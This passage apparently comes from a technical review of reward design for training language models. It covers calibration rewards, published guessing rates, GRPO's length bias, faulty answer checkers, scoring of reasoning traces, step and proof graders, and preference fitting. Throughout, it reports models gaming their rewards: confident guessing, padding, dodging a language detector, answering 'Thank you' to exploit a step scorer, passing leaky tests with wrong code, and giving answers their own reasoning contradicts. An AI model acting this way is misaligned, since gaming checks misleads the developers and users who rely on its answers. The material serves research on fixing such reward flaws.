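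They tested the Brier version on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, using HotpotQA questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the supplied text often did not contain the whole answer. They trained the model on 20,000 questions with the plain 1-or-0 reward and, separately, with the Brier term added. *Calibration error* here is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence.

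| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| 1-or-0 reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the plain reward was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37. These add up to 1, so its stated confidence was apparently close to 100% on almost every answer. Adding the Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On mathematics, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

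The comparison is a little unfair to the plain reward, because the model trained with it had no training in stating its confidence and the researchers only asked for it at the end. They also trained a second model to predict whether the first one's answers were right. This second model had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tests, so most of the gain is available without changing the reward, though this requires running two models. An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still large. A user who accepted only answers above some confidence threshold would often accept wrong answers or reject right ones.

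### How often leading models guess

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Their firm, Artificial Analysis, runs it on new models and publishes a "hallucination rate". The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate is roughly how often a model answers anyway when it does not know.

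Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in late October, gives the rates for Claude Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, gives the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra. The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is calculated from its published scores. It answered 79% of questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which implies that it gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, out of the 21% it did not get right.

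| Model | Company | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | Anthropic | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | Google | 4% |

Rates can change quickly between models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate on an earlier version of the test fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

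A low rate doesn't show that a model can answer the questions, since a model that refused every one would score 0%. Claude Fable 5.2 had a high rate but also the highest net score, because it answered so many questions correctly. The rate also counts honest mistakes, so it treats a confident wrong answer the same as a date picked at random.

These figures alone do not show that a 1-or-0 reward caused the guessing, because a company could reach the same lower rate by changing the reward, by training on examples of refusals, or by telling the model to be careful. The test does give companies a reason to lower their rates. Its net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, the penalty for a threshold of 0.5, and the test is one of nine in the firm's main index. This is a small move towards what Kalai and colleagues wanted.

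### Long wrong answers

Some of what a model learns under a 1-or-0 reward comes from the way the algorithm uses the score. One example is GRPO's division by answer length, the suspected cause of some of the growth in R1-Zero's answers. If an answer has advantage A and length L, each token gets a weight of A/L. Take two wrong answers, each with an advantage of −1:

| Length | Weight per token in GRPO | Weight per token when dividing by 1,000 |
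|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.001 |

Correct answers are reinforced instead of penalised, and GRPO reinforces each token of the short answer ten times as strongly as each token of the long one. The algorithm therefore favours shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

The reward does not depend on length, and both wrong answers get 0. A designer who added up the rewards by hand would find no error, because the preference for longer wrong answers comes from the training objective.

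*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes a fix called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It divides by a constant, such as the maximum permitted length, as in the last column of the table. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right. Dividing by the standard deviation is partly why the lucky guess above had an advantage of 2.65, while a correct answer in a group with four right and four wrong has an advantage of 1.

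The researchers compared the two algorithms by training a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with a 1-or-0 reward. Answers grew longer under both algorithms while the reward was rising. When the reward levelled off, GRPO's answers kept growing, but Dr. GRPO's did not. On five mathematics tests, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's, with no loss of overall accuracy. So only some of the lengthening seems to accompany real improvement.

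Dr. GRPO makes both changes at once, so this comparison cannot show how much each contributed. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) adds evidence that training on wrong answers contributes to longer outputs. A simpler training method, which also spread each answer's score over its length, produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones. Verma now recommends Dr. GRPO as the standard fix when answers get longer but accuracy does not change.

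### When the checker is wrong

A program that compares text may reject "1/2" when the reference answer is "0.5". This kind of mistake is common. Gupta and Joshi report that on mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct.

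Checkers for computer code tend to err the other way, by accepting wrong answers. They run the program on a set of tests, and a wrong program can pass if there are too few tests. In one experiment, an automated attacker found patches that passed the tests but were known to be incorrect for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair tasks. Language models used as checkers also tend to accept wrong answers. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

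Suppose a checker accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share n of correct ones, at random. A correct answer then earns 1 − n on average and a wrong one earns f, so the difference that training can use is

J = 1 − n − f.

For the two mathematics checkers, J is about 0.90 and 0.50. As long as J is above zero, correct answers still receive higher rewards on average, and training should mostly be slower. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. That result may overstate how well training tolerates wrong rewards, since a related Qwen model improves on the same test even when its rewards are random. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed.

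Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones, because a model can learn the pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied this by planting errors in checkers. Gupta and Joshi report that when a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. Another checker rejected every answer in English, which at first meant nearly every answer, but this only delayed learning. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

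A flaw in the reward does little harm if the model cannot exploit it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on programming tasks whose tests sometimes passed wrong code. Gupta and Joshi report that the leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other tasks by only 0.20 points. The amount of wrong code earning a reward stayed flat during training. The flaws differed from task to task, so presumably no single trick worked often enough for the models to learn it.

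A checker's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it will affect training. One checker was far more accurate than a common rule-based program, but using it as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. In another study, asking a small language model to reconsider each rejection added 2.6 to 2.8 points. These gains are useful but much smaller than the difference between a checker with a learnable loophole and one without. Most of the evidence comes from one family of models, Qwen, which was used in 44 of the survey's 46 studies that trained a model.

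### Why nobody worried

The 1-or-0 rule came from exams and benchmarks, where every question has an answer and nobody acts on a wrong one. In most exams, a wrong guess scores the same as a blank. Those who adopted the rule for training assumed that a model trained to score well would also be useful when nobody had the answer key. Some exam boards had already seen the problem with leaving wrong guesses unpenalised. Earlier versions of the American SAT took marks off for wrong answers, and India's engineering entrance exam has done the same.

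Dividing by length probably began as sensible code. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose formula does not include it. The paper suggests that programmers carried it over from the first stage of training, in which they pack text into blocks of equal length. Dividing by length there means dividing by a constant, which favours no block over another. In reinforcement learning, answers vary in length, so the same code does not weight them equally.

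DeepSeek chose rule-based rewards for R1-Zero partly because it considered them hard to exploit. Gupta and Joshi think this was sound, since such rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers. But a checker can work perfectly and still test the wrong thing. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the intended problem. Similarly, a program that compares only final answers will accept a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. Whether that counts as an error depends on what the designer wanted to teach.

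## Rewarding the reasoning itself

People who want a model to reason well usually want at least five things. Each step should follow from the previous ones. The answer should depend on the steps, so that the trace isn't a write-up of a conclusion the model would have given anyway. The trace should include enough detail for a reader to check the argument. The model should express doubt where it is warranted, and it shouldn't pad.

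A trace can have some of these qualities and lack others. Suppose two models work out 15% of 80. The first writes "10% of 80 is 8. Half of that is 4. 8 + 4 = 12", and then repeats the same check for a page. The second writes "10% of 80 is 9. Half of that is 3. 9 + 3 = 12", making two mistakes that happen to cancel. A grader gives one point for each quality:

| Quality | Padded trace | Lucky trace |
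|---|---|---|
| Valid steps | 1 | 0 |
| Answer depends on the steps | 1 | 1 |
| Enough detail to check | 1 | 1 |
| Proper doubt | 1 | 1 |
| No padding | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 |

An outcome reward gives both traces a score of 1, and this grader gives both a 4. Neither trace gets an advantage over the other, so training on either reward doesn't discourage the padding or the mistakes.

The second row of the table is an assumption. Either model might have been able to answer 12 without writing anything, and its trace would look the same.

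### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found a way to measure this. They cut a trace off after its first k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability pₖ that it gives the answer it gave in the end. If the full trace has T tokens, its *Causal Importance of Reasoning*, or CIR, is

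CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)].

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here, it compares the chance of giving that answer with the chance of giving any other. It is 0 when the distributions are the same and at most 1 when measured in bits.

Suppose the probability of the final answer in a ten-token trace is 0.25 after each of the first eight tokens and 1 after each of the last two. The divergence is about 0.55 at each of the first eight cuts and 0 at the others, so CIR is 0.44. If the probability is instead 0.95 from the first token, CIR is about 0.02, because the trace hardly changes that probability.

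Their second metric, *Sufficiency of Reasoning* or SR, concerns whether an outsider can follow the trace. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears in the trace t, which leaves t′. A second model then reads t′ and works out an answer, once with the question q and once without it:

SR = 1 if answer(q, t′) = answer(t′), and 0 otherwise.

If the trace contains everything needed, seeing the question should make no difference to the second model. Taken literally, the formula also gives 1 when that model finds no answer with or without the question, but vague traces scored near 0 in the experiments, so the researchers presumably treat those cases as failures. The test is lenient because a trace can pass with steps missing.

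Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 tasks, one at a time, using GRPO and rewarding only the answer. The tasks included ciphers, sudoku and rotating a grid of numbers. CIR fell in 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell in 17, roughly what one would expect if the reward affected neither. In 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1.

Both metrics rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. SR fell in 63% of the tasks where accuracy rose by less. But the 50-point threshold is approximate. On the hardest problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition questions, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, and both metrics still rose, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

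This is probably because many of the puzzles don't need written reasoning. The researchers also trained the same model to answer without writing a trace. On tasks where both metrics had ended below 0.15, it did about as well this way, averaging 5 points better. On the other tasks, the model that wrote a trace was 18 points more accurate. So an outcome reward seems to preserve reasoning where it helps the model get the answer, and to let it decay elsewhere. In one run on futoshiki, a number puzzle, the trace decayed until it contained only the prompt's placeholder text, "reasoning process here".

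Neither metric checks whether the steps are valid. Yu and colleagues print a trace from the end of the MATH run as an example of longer and clearer reasoning. The problem asks for the area between y = |x| and y = 3 − |x|, which is a square of area 4.5. The trace instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). This is the wrong region, but its area is also 4.5, so an outcome reward gives the trace full credit.

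### Two remedies

The first remedy is to show the model good reasoning before reinforcement learning starts. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both metrics had ended near zero and collected traces from a stronger model, o3-mini. They trained their model to imitate the traces but not the final answers, then ran the usual training with an outcome reward.

| Example traces | Final CIR | Final SR |
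|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 30% with no examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The reward was the same in every row. At least on these tasks, poor reasoning came partly from the model's starting point, and a designer could fix much of it without changing the reward.

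The second remedy does change the reward, by adding CIR or SR to the score for the answer. When the two parts had equal weight, both metrics rose and final accuracy stayed about the same. Rewarding one metric generally raised the other. A model could cheat on SR by copying the question into the trace, so the researchers also tried a stricter version that first removes any paraphrase of the question. Scores rose on that version too. The added terms don't give the model information about how to solve a task, so they didn't reliably help on tasks it almost never solved.

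CIR looks easier to exploit. In the ten-token example, the answer became certain only after the eighth token. Adding 30 tokens of filler at the front, with the probability staying at 0.25 throughout, would increase the uncertain part from 80% of the trace to 95%. CIR would rise from 0.44 to 0.52 without any improvement in the reasoning. Yu and colleagues don't report this happening, but they find a correlation of 0.7 between CIR and trace length in their smallest model. This could mean that longer traces contribute more to the answer or that length inflates the score.

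The study tested only small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. SR generally rose during training in the 7-billion-parameter model, so the decline may be less of a problem in larger models.

### Right answers that contradict their reasoning

A model's reasoning can also point to one answer while the model gives another. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) studies this in a model that answers questions about images. In one example, the reasoning arrives at −11 but the final answer is 10, which counts as correct.

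They trained the model with four rewards. The first scored only the answer, and the other three each added a score for the reasoning. One of these used a model to mark each step true or false, then averaged the marks. A *pointwise* reward had a language model grade each trace separately from 0 to 1. A *groupwise* reward had the same language model rank all the correct answers to a question together. The table gives averages over five tests.

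| Reward | Accuracy | Correct but inconsistent | Correct and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
| Answer only | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
| With step scores | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.8% |
| With pointwise grades | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
| With groupwise ranking | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

With the outcome reward, accuracy rose by 4.6 points and the share of correct but inconsistent answers rose by 4.5, so nearly all of the gain came from answers that the model's own reasoning didn't support. This may be because guessing earns reward here too. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that models guess an answer and then check it because an outcome reward treats this the same as deriving the answer, but it doesn't test the idea experimentally.

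Groupwise ranking moves reward from weaker correct answers to stronger ones. Each correct answer scores 1 point for every correct answer ranked below it and half a point for every tie, divided by the number of other correct answers. Subtracting the average score gives an adjustment, which is added to the 1 point the answer earns for being correct. If A ranks first among four correct answers, B and C tie, and D ranks last, the scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the adjustments are +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5, and the final rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. A wrong answer gets 0, however well it is written.

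Ranking also gave steadier rewards than grading. When Jia and colleagues scored the same answers four times, the variance of the reward was 0.016 with ranking and 0.026 with separate grades. Some of that difference may come from the wrong answers, which always get 0 under ranking.

The language model that graded and ranked the traces had no access to the images. It could detect that an argument contradicted its conclusion, but often not that a diagram had been misread. The model that measured inconsistency sometimes wrongly flagged an answer because the meaning of "option B" appeared only in the picture, or because the answer changed late in the trace with little explanation.

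An outcome reward doesn't always make inconsistency worse. When the researchers used the same training method on text-only arithmetic problems instead of questions about images, correct but inconsistent answers fell from 1.9% to 1.2% on the same five tests. The effect of an outcome reward on reasoning therefore depends on the training problems, but these two sets differ in too many ways to tell which difference was responsible.

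### Scoring each step

The idea of scoring each step predates that comparison. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared a reward model trained on final answers (outcome supervision) with one trained on people's judgments of every step. They collected 800,000 step labels, and their system solved 78% of a representative sample of MATH problems using the reward model trained on steps. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain over outcome supervision at about 8%.

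Lightman and colleagues used their step scorer to judge solutions from a fixed model, which couldn't adapt to the scorer. They did not use reinforcement learning to improve that model. Using the same scores as a process reward would reward the model for whatever the scorer overrates, so the result may not carry over to training.

Labels from people are expensive, and *LeanPRM* (2026) describes two cheaper sources. One is to stop a solution after some step and have a model finish it many times. If six of eight continuations from one step reach the right answer but only one of eight from the next step does, the second step was probably a mistake. However, a capable model can recover from a bad step and make it look harmless. The other source is a proof checker such as Lean, which checks each formal step exactly. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses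 Lean's results directly as step rewards and carries the first error forward to later steps. *LeanPRM* uses labels from Lean to train a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language.

Once every step has a score, the designer still has to combine the scores. Suppose a good step scores 0.9 and a mistake scores 0.1. One solution has four good steps. Another has a mistake in the third step. The last has the same mistake, plus six harmless restatements of things already known, each scoring 0.9.

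| Solution | Sum | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four good steps | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Three good steps, one mistake | 2.8 | 0.70 | 0.1 |
| The same, with six restatements | 8.2 | 0.82 | 0.1 |

Summing the step scores ranks the padded, mistaken solution far above the correct one, which is the same problem as the soccer agent tapping the ball. Averaging them ranks the correct solution first, but a model can still raise its reward by adding filler to a mistaken solution. If the reward is the lowest step score, adding filler doesn't raise it.

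In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models on mathematics, using either the sum of the step scores or the lowest one as the reward. They trained the step scorer on the labels from Lightman and colleagues. With the sum, the run collapsed at training step 25. The scorer gave high scores to opening remarks about how to approach a problem and low scores to flawed attempts at solving it, so the model learned to write the remarks and stop. By training step 80, its average on five tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

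When the lowest score in a solution determined the reward, training was stable for more than 200 steps and reached the same accuracy as an outcome reward in about 30% as many steps. This process reward didn't use an answer key. The five scores that Cheng and colleagues report average 48.3% for both rewards, although they give the process reward's average as 49.3%, which doesn't match its scores.

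At training step 270, however, the model began to exploit another loophole by answering with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The scorer reads a solution from left to right and judges each step without checking whether another follows, so it finds no error to penalize in "Thank you". Cheng and colleagues saw this kind of failure in every run that relied on the step scorer alone. Adding an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems prevented it and raised the average to 53.3%, though almost all of that improvement came from one test, on which accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%.

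### Why DeepSeek gave up on step scores

DeepSeek tried process rewards early in its work on R1 and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the company's reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a model to score the steps also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the trained model exploits the scorer's flaws, and developers then need a system for retraining the scorer.

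"Inevitably" is a strong word, but DeepSeek had seen a similar problem elsewhere. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how training against a learned model of helpfulness could raise the reward while performance on complex reasoning got worse. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), by other researchers, reports that step scores led to nonsensical text and unnecessary steps. It proposes two fixes, one to stop the model from exploiting the scorer and one to keep the total reward bounded.

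The last of DeepSeek's three objections can be answered, at least for a while, by combining the scores better or mixing in some known answers. The first two are harder to answer outside mathematics. When someone is deciding whether a contract is valid, or why a machine keeps breaking down, a step may be reasonable without being correct or incorrect, and people may disagree about where one step ends and the next begins.

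### Mixing step scores with answer scores

Combining step scores with checks against known answers might speed up learning without letting the model exploit the step scores. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) tried several such mixtures in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, using school arithmetic problems and a tiny model of half a billion parameters. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a worked solution, with a penalty for running too long.

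| Weight on steps | Weight on answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |

Accuracy increased with the weight on steps, except that a small weight produced lower accuracy than none. The researchers suggest that the two signals conflict at that setting, but it could also be an unlucky run.

On 45 questions, the traces from the model trained only on steps were logically well formed 22% of the time, compared with 56% for the untrained model, 40% for the outcome reward and 60% for the mixture with 0.9 on steps. Training only on steps also produced the longest traces, and they often contained contradictions. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that this reward improved the traces. The sample is small and the result comes from one tiny model, but it is a plain case of a reward for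 individual steps improving the answers while the argument as a whole got worse. The method also needs a worked solution to every problem, and a model loses reward for taking a different valid route.

The best weight may also change during training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained agents to edit video, with a process reward for the quality of each turn. At a fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after the 30th update while success at the task fell. The agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before producing a final result. The researchers reduced the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30. With this change, the score on one type of task rose 0.141 above the untrained model's, compared with 0.050 for an outcome reward alone. This is temporary shaping, much like the crash penalty that starts small and grows.

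### Grading whole proofs

A proof has no final answer to check, so rewarding a proof means rewarding its reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a grader that scores the entire proof, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatal flaw.

To train the grader, mathematicians scored a set of proofs by these rules. The grader then wrote an analysis of each proof and gave its own score, and its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the mathematicians'. This reward has the same weakness as any outcome reward. If a proof deserves 0, the grader gets the full reward for scoring it 0, even when the faults it lists don't exist.

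The researchers therefore trained a second grader to check the first one's analyses, again starting from mathematicians' scores. They multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's score, so that inventing faults lowered that reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first grader's scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. However, the second grader measured this quality, so the increase partly reflects the first grader getting better at satisfying the second.

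The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work. If the grader gives the proof a score of s, and the model predicted s′, the reward for a response in the right format is

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m,

where m is the second grader's mark for the self-assessment. Suppose the proof is worthless, so that s is 0. A model that admits this, and explains the flaw properly, earns 0.24. A model that calls the proof perfect earns 0. For a proof that deserves 0.5, an honest assessment brings the total to 0.62, while claiming perfection brings at most 0.50. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The reward pays for proper doubt, which the 1-or-0 rule doesn't, and solving the problem is still worth much more than admitting failure.

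As the proofs improve, their mistakes become harder to find, and the grader needs new labelled examples. Shao and colleagues automated most of the labelling. The grader analyses each new proof many times, and the second grader checks every fault it reports. If the second grader confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets a score of 1. Unclear cases go to a person or are thrown away. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its scores agreed well with those of experts.

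Given a great deal of computing time, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the top human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on DeepSeek's own graders. But the results don't show how much the reward contributed. For each problem the model began with 64 attempts, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, and Shao and colleagues don't report how a model trained with a simpler reward would do with the same computing time.

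Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) separate the stages of training more clearly in *QED-Nano*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 olympiad problems. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, with up to 7 points for intermediate results, deductions for particular gaps and a list of claims that earn nothing. A smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, applied the schemes during training because it was faster than a version six times its size and graded nearly as well.

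| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| After imitating proofs from DeepSeekMath-V2 | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| After training on the graded reward | 40.0% | 44.9% |

Nearly all the improvement on the first set of problems came from imitation, but on the second set the reward added almost 12 points. The reward also helped on olympiad questions with a final answer, where accuracy rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, although the model hadn't practised on such questions.

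A team member with long experience of marking such proofs checked Gemini 3 Pro's grades on a sample. The two agreed on most problems, though Gemini was sometimes a little generous, and the evaluator found no clear evidence that the model was gaming the grader. They disagreed sharply about one solution, a long calculation for an olympiad geometry problem, which the evaluator rejected for an algebraic error and too many gaps. The check is somewhat reassuring, but it provides little evidence about how far the training grader could be fooled, because the model trained against GPT-OSS-20B and Gemini graded the tests.

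The evaluator also noticed a strong preference for heavy calculation in geometry. Qu and colleagues think this probably reflects what current training rewards. A correct calculation and an elegant argument can both earn 7 out of 7, so if calculation earns full marks more often, training will favour it.

A single grade still gives every token of a long proof the same credit. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes applying each rubric judgment to the steps it concerns. Rubrics are now also common for open-ended tasks, which have no proof to check.

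### Hard to score, or badly scored so far?

All this may mean that good reasoning is hard to score. Models can exploit step scorers, graders themselves need grading, and every score leaves out some quality that people care about. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned step scorer brings back the weakness that automatic checking had removed for final answers, and proposes checking steps with programs instead. Penalizing what a model writes can also hide its bad reasoning, as Google found after an accident in training.

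The other reading is that designers have mostly scored reasoning badly, and the evidence for this is better than the long list of failures suggests. Cheng and colleagues kept the same scorer but changed how they combined its scores for each reasoning step, and training that had collapsed at training step 25 ran for more than 200 steps. Jia and colleagues got a better result from the same language model by asking it to rank traces instead of grading them one by one. These changes are simple, and there are probably more to find.

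The second reading seems closer to the truth for mathematics. Experts largely agree on whether a proof is valid, so a grader has something definite to learn, and mathematicians can check the result. This reasoning doesn't apply to subjects in which experts disagree about what makes an argument sound, and there is little evidence here about those subjects either way.

The case for resistance is strongest for the second quality in the list, that the answer should depend on the steps. Two models can write identical traces even if only one of them needed the trace to reach its answer. No grader can tell them apart by reading the traces, and any fixed score for the text will reward both equally. CIR avoids this problem by cutting the trace short and running the model again, so it scores the model's behaviour as well as the text. Yu and colleagues did this, but a model might also learn to score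 well by holding back its answer until the end.

The reward based on the lowest step score looked sound at training step 200 but broke down at step 270, so a short run can't show that a grader is safe. A better test would train a model against one of the newer proof graders for much longer, and have mathematicians who didn't help build the grader mark the proofs at intervals.

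## Handing the judgment to raters or to a language model

P25's reward for Hungry Thirsty failed because one person chose four numbers badly. A designer can avoid choosing the numbers herself by asking people which of two answers is better and fitting a reward to their choices, by having a language model mark answers against a list of criteria, or by having a language model write the reward code. Developers use these methods mostly where good behaviour is easier to recognise than to define. But raters and language models have their own preferences, and training can turn a mild preference into a fixed rule.

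### Fitting a reward to people's choices

A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, without having to say how good either answer is. Developers then train a reward model to predict these choices, usually with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) is the reward of answer A, and P is the chance that a rater picks A over B. P depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 50% if the rewards are equal, about 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and about 88% if A's reward is higher by 2. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

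*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Please suggest a drink", with coffee and tea as the possible answers. Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose coffee. The formula fits best when e^(r(coffee) − r(tea)) = 60/40, so coffee's reward is higher than tea's by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The reward model then predicts the 60/40 split exactly.

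The fitted reward doesn't capture why 60 of the 100 people chose coffee and 40 chose tea. They may all be nearly indifferent, each picking coffee six times out of ten, in which case always suggesting coffee does little harm. Or 60 of them may always want coffee and 40 always want tea, in which case always suggesting coffee gives 40 people the wrong drink every time. The choices and the fitted reward look the same in both cases.

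The formula also assumes that preferences are never circular. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair, although the actual split is two to one.

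Disagreement between raters is common. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two earlier projects, even with trained labelers.

### How the minority's answer disappears

A model that maximises only the coffee-and-tea reward will always suggest coffee, even if the split is just 51 to 49, because an expected reward never favours variety. Xiao and colleagues call this *preference collapse*.

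Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the old model. If 60% of raters prefer coffee to tea, training with a penalty of strength β multiplies the old model's odds of suggesting coffee rather than tea by 1.5^(1/β). The table shows how often the trained model then suggests coffee.

| Penalty strength β | Old model: coffee 10% | Old model: coffee 50% | Old model: coffee 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
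| 1 | 14% | 60% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 69% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 98% | 99.8% |

The trained model matches the raters only when β is 1 and the old model was evenly balanced. With a weak penalty, tea almost never appears. With a strong penalty, the old model's probabilities can outweigh the raters' preferences, so a drink most raters prefer appears 14% of the time. Xiao and colleagues stress this second problem because no real language model starts out evenly balanced. In their experiments, the old model often put almost all the probability on one of two answers when the reward model did not.

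Whether collapse is a fault depends on what the answers are for. If 60 people always want coffee and 40 always want tea, a model that always says coffee satisfies 60% of them. A model that copies the split satisfies 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), because it often suggests tea to coffee drinkers. Copying the split makes more sense when someone uses the model to find out what people think. Asking each person first would work better than either policy, but raters who only compare two suggestions never see that option.

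Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with a bonus for randomness, restricted to answers that were reasonably likely under the old model. In theory, this makes the trained model match the reward model's split. On Llama-2-7B, it reduced the mismatch between the two from 2.23 to 1.57, so most of the mismatch remained. The average answer also grew from 108 tokens to 254.

The choice of answers to compare can also decide whose view wins. Suppose the raters are also offered lukewarm tea. The 60 coffee drinkers rank coffee first, tea second and lukewarm tea last, and the 40 tea drinkers rank tea first, lukewarm tea second and coffee last. Coffee still beats each of the other drinks with 60% of raters, so its average win rate is 60%. But everyone prefers tea to lukewarm tea, so tea's average win rate is (40% + 100%)/2, or 70%. If raters compare every pair equally often, tea now gets the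 highest reward, although nobody has changed their mind about coffee and tea.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) compares fitting a reward to holding an election. Under idealised conditions, fitting the Bradley–Terry formula approximates the Borda count, which scores a candidate by how often voters prefer it to the other candidates. A developer who collects comparisons and fits a reward has therefore chosen a voting rule, probably without meaning to.

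### A preference for familiar text

Raters who agree with each other can also push a model towards sameness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verbalized Sampling* that people favour text that is familiar and easy to process. In other settings, psychologists have found that people tend to like things more when they have seen them before, and to find statements more believable when they are easy to read.

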